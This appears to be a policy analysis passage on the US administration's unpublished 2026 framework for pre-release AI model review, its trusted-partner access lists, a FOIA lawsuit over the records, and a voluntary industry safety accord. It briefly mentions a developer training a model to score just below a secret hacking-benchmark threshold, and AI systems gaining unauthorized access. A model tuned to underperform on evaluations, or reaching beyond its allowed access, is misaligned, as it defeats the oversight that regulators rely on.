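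The administration chose not to restrict advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, though officials had considered measures including trade restrictions and an advisory against using them. Its August framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers and can submit for review, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models because it depends on developers cooperating before a release.

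#### China

RANE argues that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

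The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview and the reported approval. A Chinese developer is unlikely to catch up in that time, but the damage to trust could last longer. A company in Berlin choosing between Claude and a Chinese open model now knows that Washington can cut off its access to Claude without warning, while the company can keep its own copy of the Chinese model. RANE's concern about foreign sales therefore seems better founded than its concern about the speed of American research, at least if future delays stay this short.

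China was also the administration's stated reason for acting, since it feared that Chinese military intelligence would get hold of Mythos. A list of vetted organizations lowers that risk and costs less in foreign sales than a worldwide ban, but more than Anthropic's earlier practice of vetting foreign partners itself.

### The August framework

In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy", made through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The voluntary framework Trump had ordered could have supplied those rules. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that as late as July the government had released none of its procedures, standards or definitions.

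The White House finished the framework around August 1 and went over it with industry staff on August 4. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would see the details. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access or whether foreign governments would qualify.

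On September 9, a coalition told Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the White House framework for testing AI models "must be public". The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still secret. Companies were meanwhile trying to work out how to join the trusted-partner program. Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

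#### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal bodies on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Later in September, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework and the documents identifying the trusted partners.

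The administration then declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In an October 30 letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages). It had to supply an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes that index.

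The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17. They identify trusted partners that Bot Mutiny describes as "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says it drew these partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

These descriptions show more about how trusted partners were selected than anything officials have announced. Developers apparently submit lists of customers, and the government tells them which ones it has cleared. That amounts to advance permission, at least for early access, and is consistent with the earlier evidence that Lutnick drew most of Annex A from Glasswing's members. The messages began more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing customers before they had settled the rules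 for doing so.

One of the 28 records is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Lutnick's letter of June 26, since the sender and date both fit. But Mythos 5 had already launched on June 9, so its partners would not strictly have been getting access before release.

The government pointed to a single record for the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order dated May 24 that includes a discussion of authorities between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The framework may still have a legal basis, and a truly voluntary program may need very little. But officials would need a law that lets them block a customer from getting a model.

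The government cited national security and commercial confidentiality to justify most of the secrecy. Some of that secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the hacking benchmark could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Naming every trusted partner would also show attackers where to look for access to a powerful model.

Neither reason applies to the criteria for becoming a partner. Officials could state what security an applicant needs and whether foreign organizations qualify without naming anyone, much as Anthropic now does for its own program. According to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on a proposal for published criteria of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar compromise for the models, keeping the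 tests classified but publishing a measure of computing power or ability so that developers know whether they face review.

In October, the legal website Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), whose title refers to a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who can see the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so neither piece independently supports the other.

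No public primary document defines "trusted partner". Trump used the term in his order without explaining it, and the framework and Lutnick's annex have not been published.

### The September 29 accord

Trump and six technology companies took a different approach on September 29, when they signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that the companies agreed to guard against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

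The accord is further from licensing than Lutnick's list was. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Auditors would check how a company controls its own systems, but the companies did not, as reported, agree to seek permission for each release or customer. The reported terms do not explain how a hospital or a foreign utility could become a trusted partner. Because the accord is voluntary, it also does not remove the Commerce Department's claimed power to require an export license.
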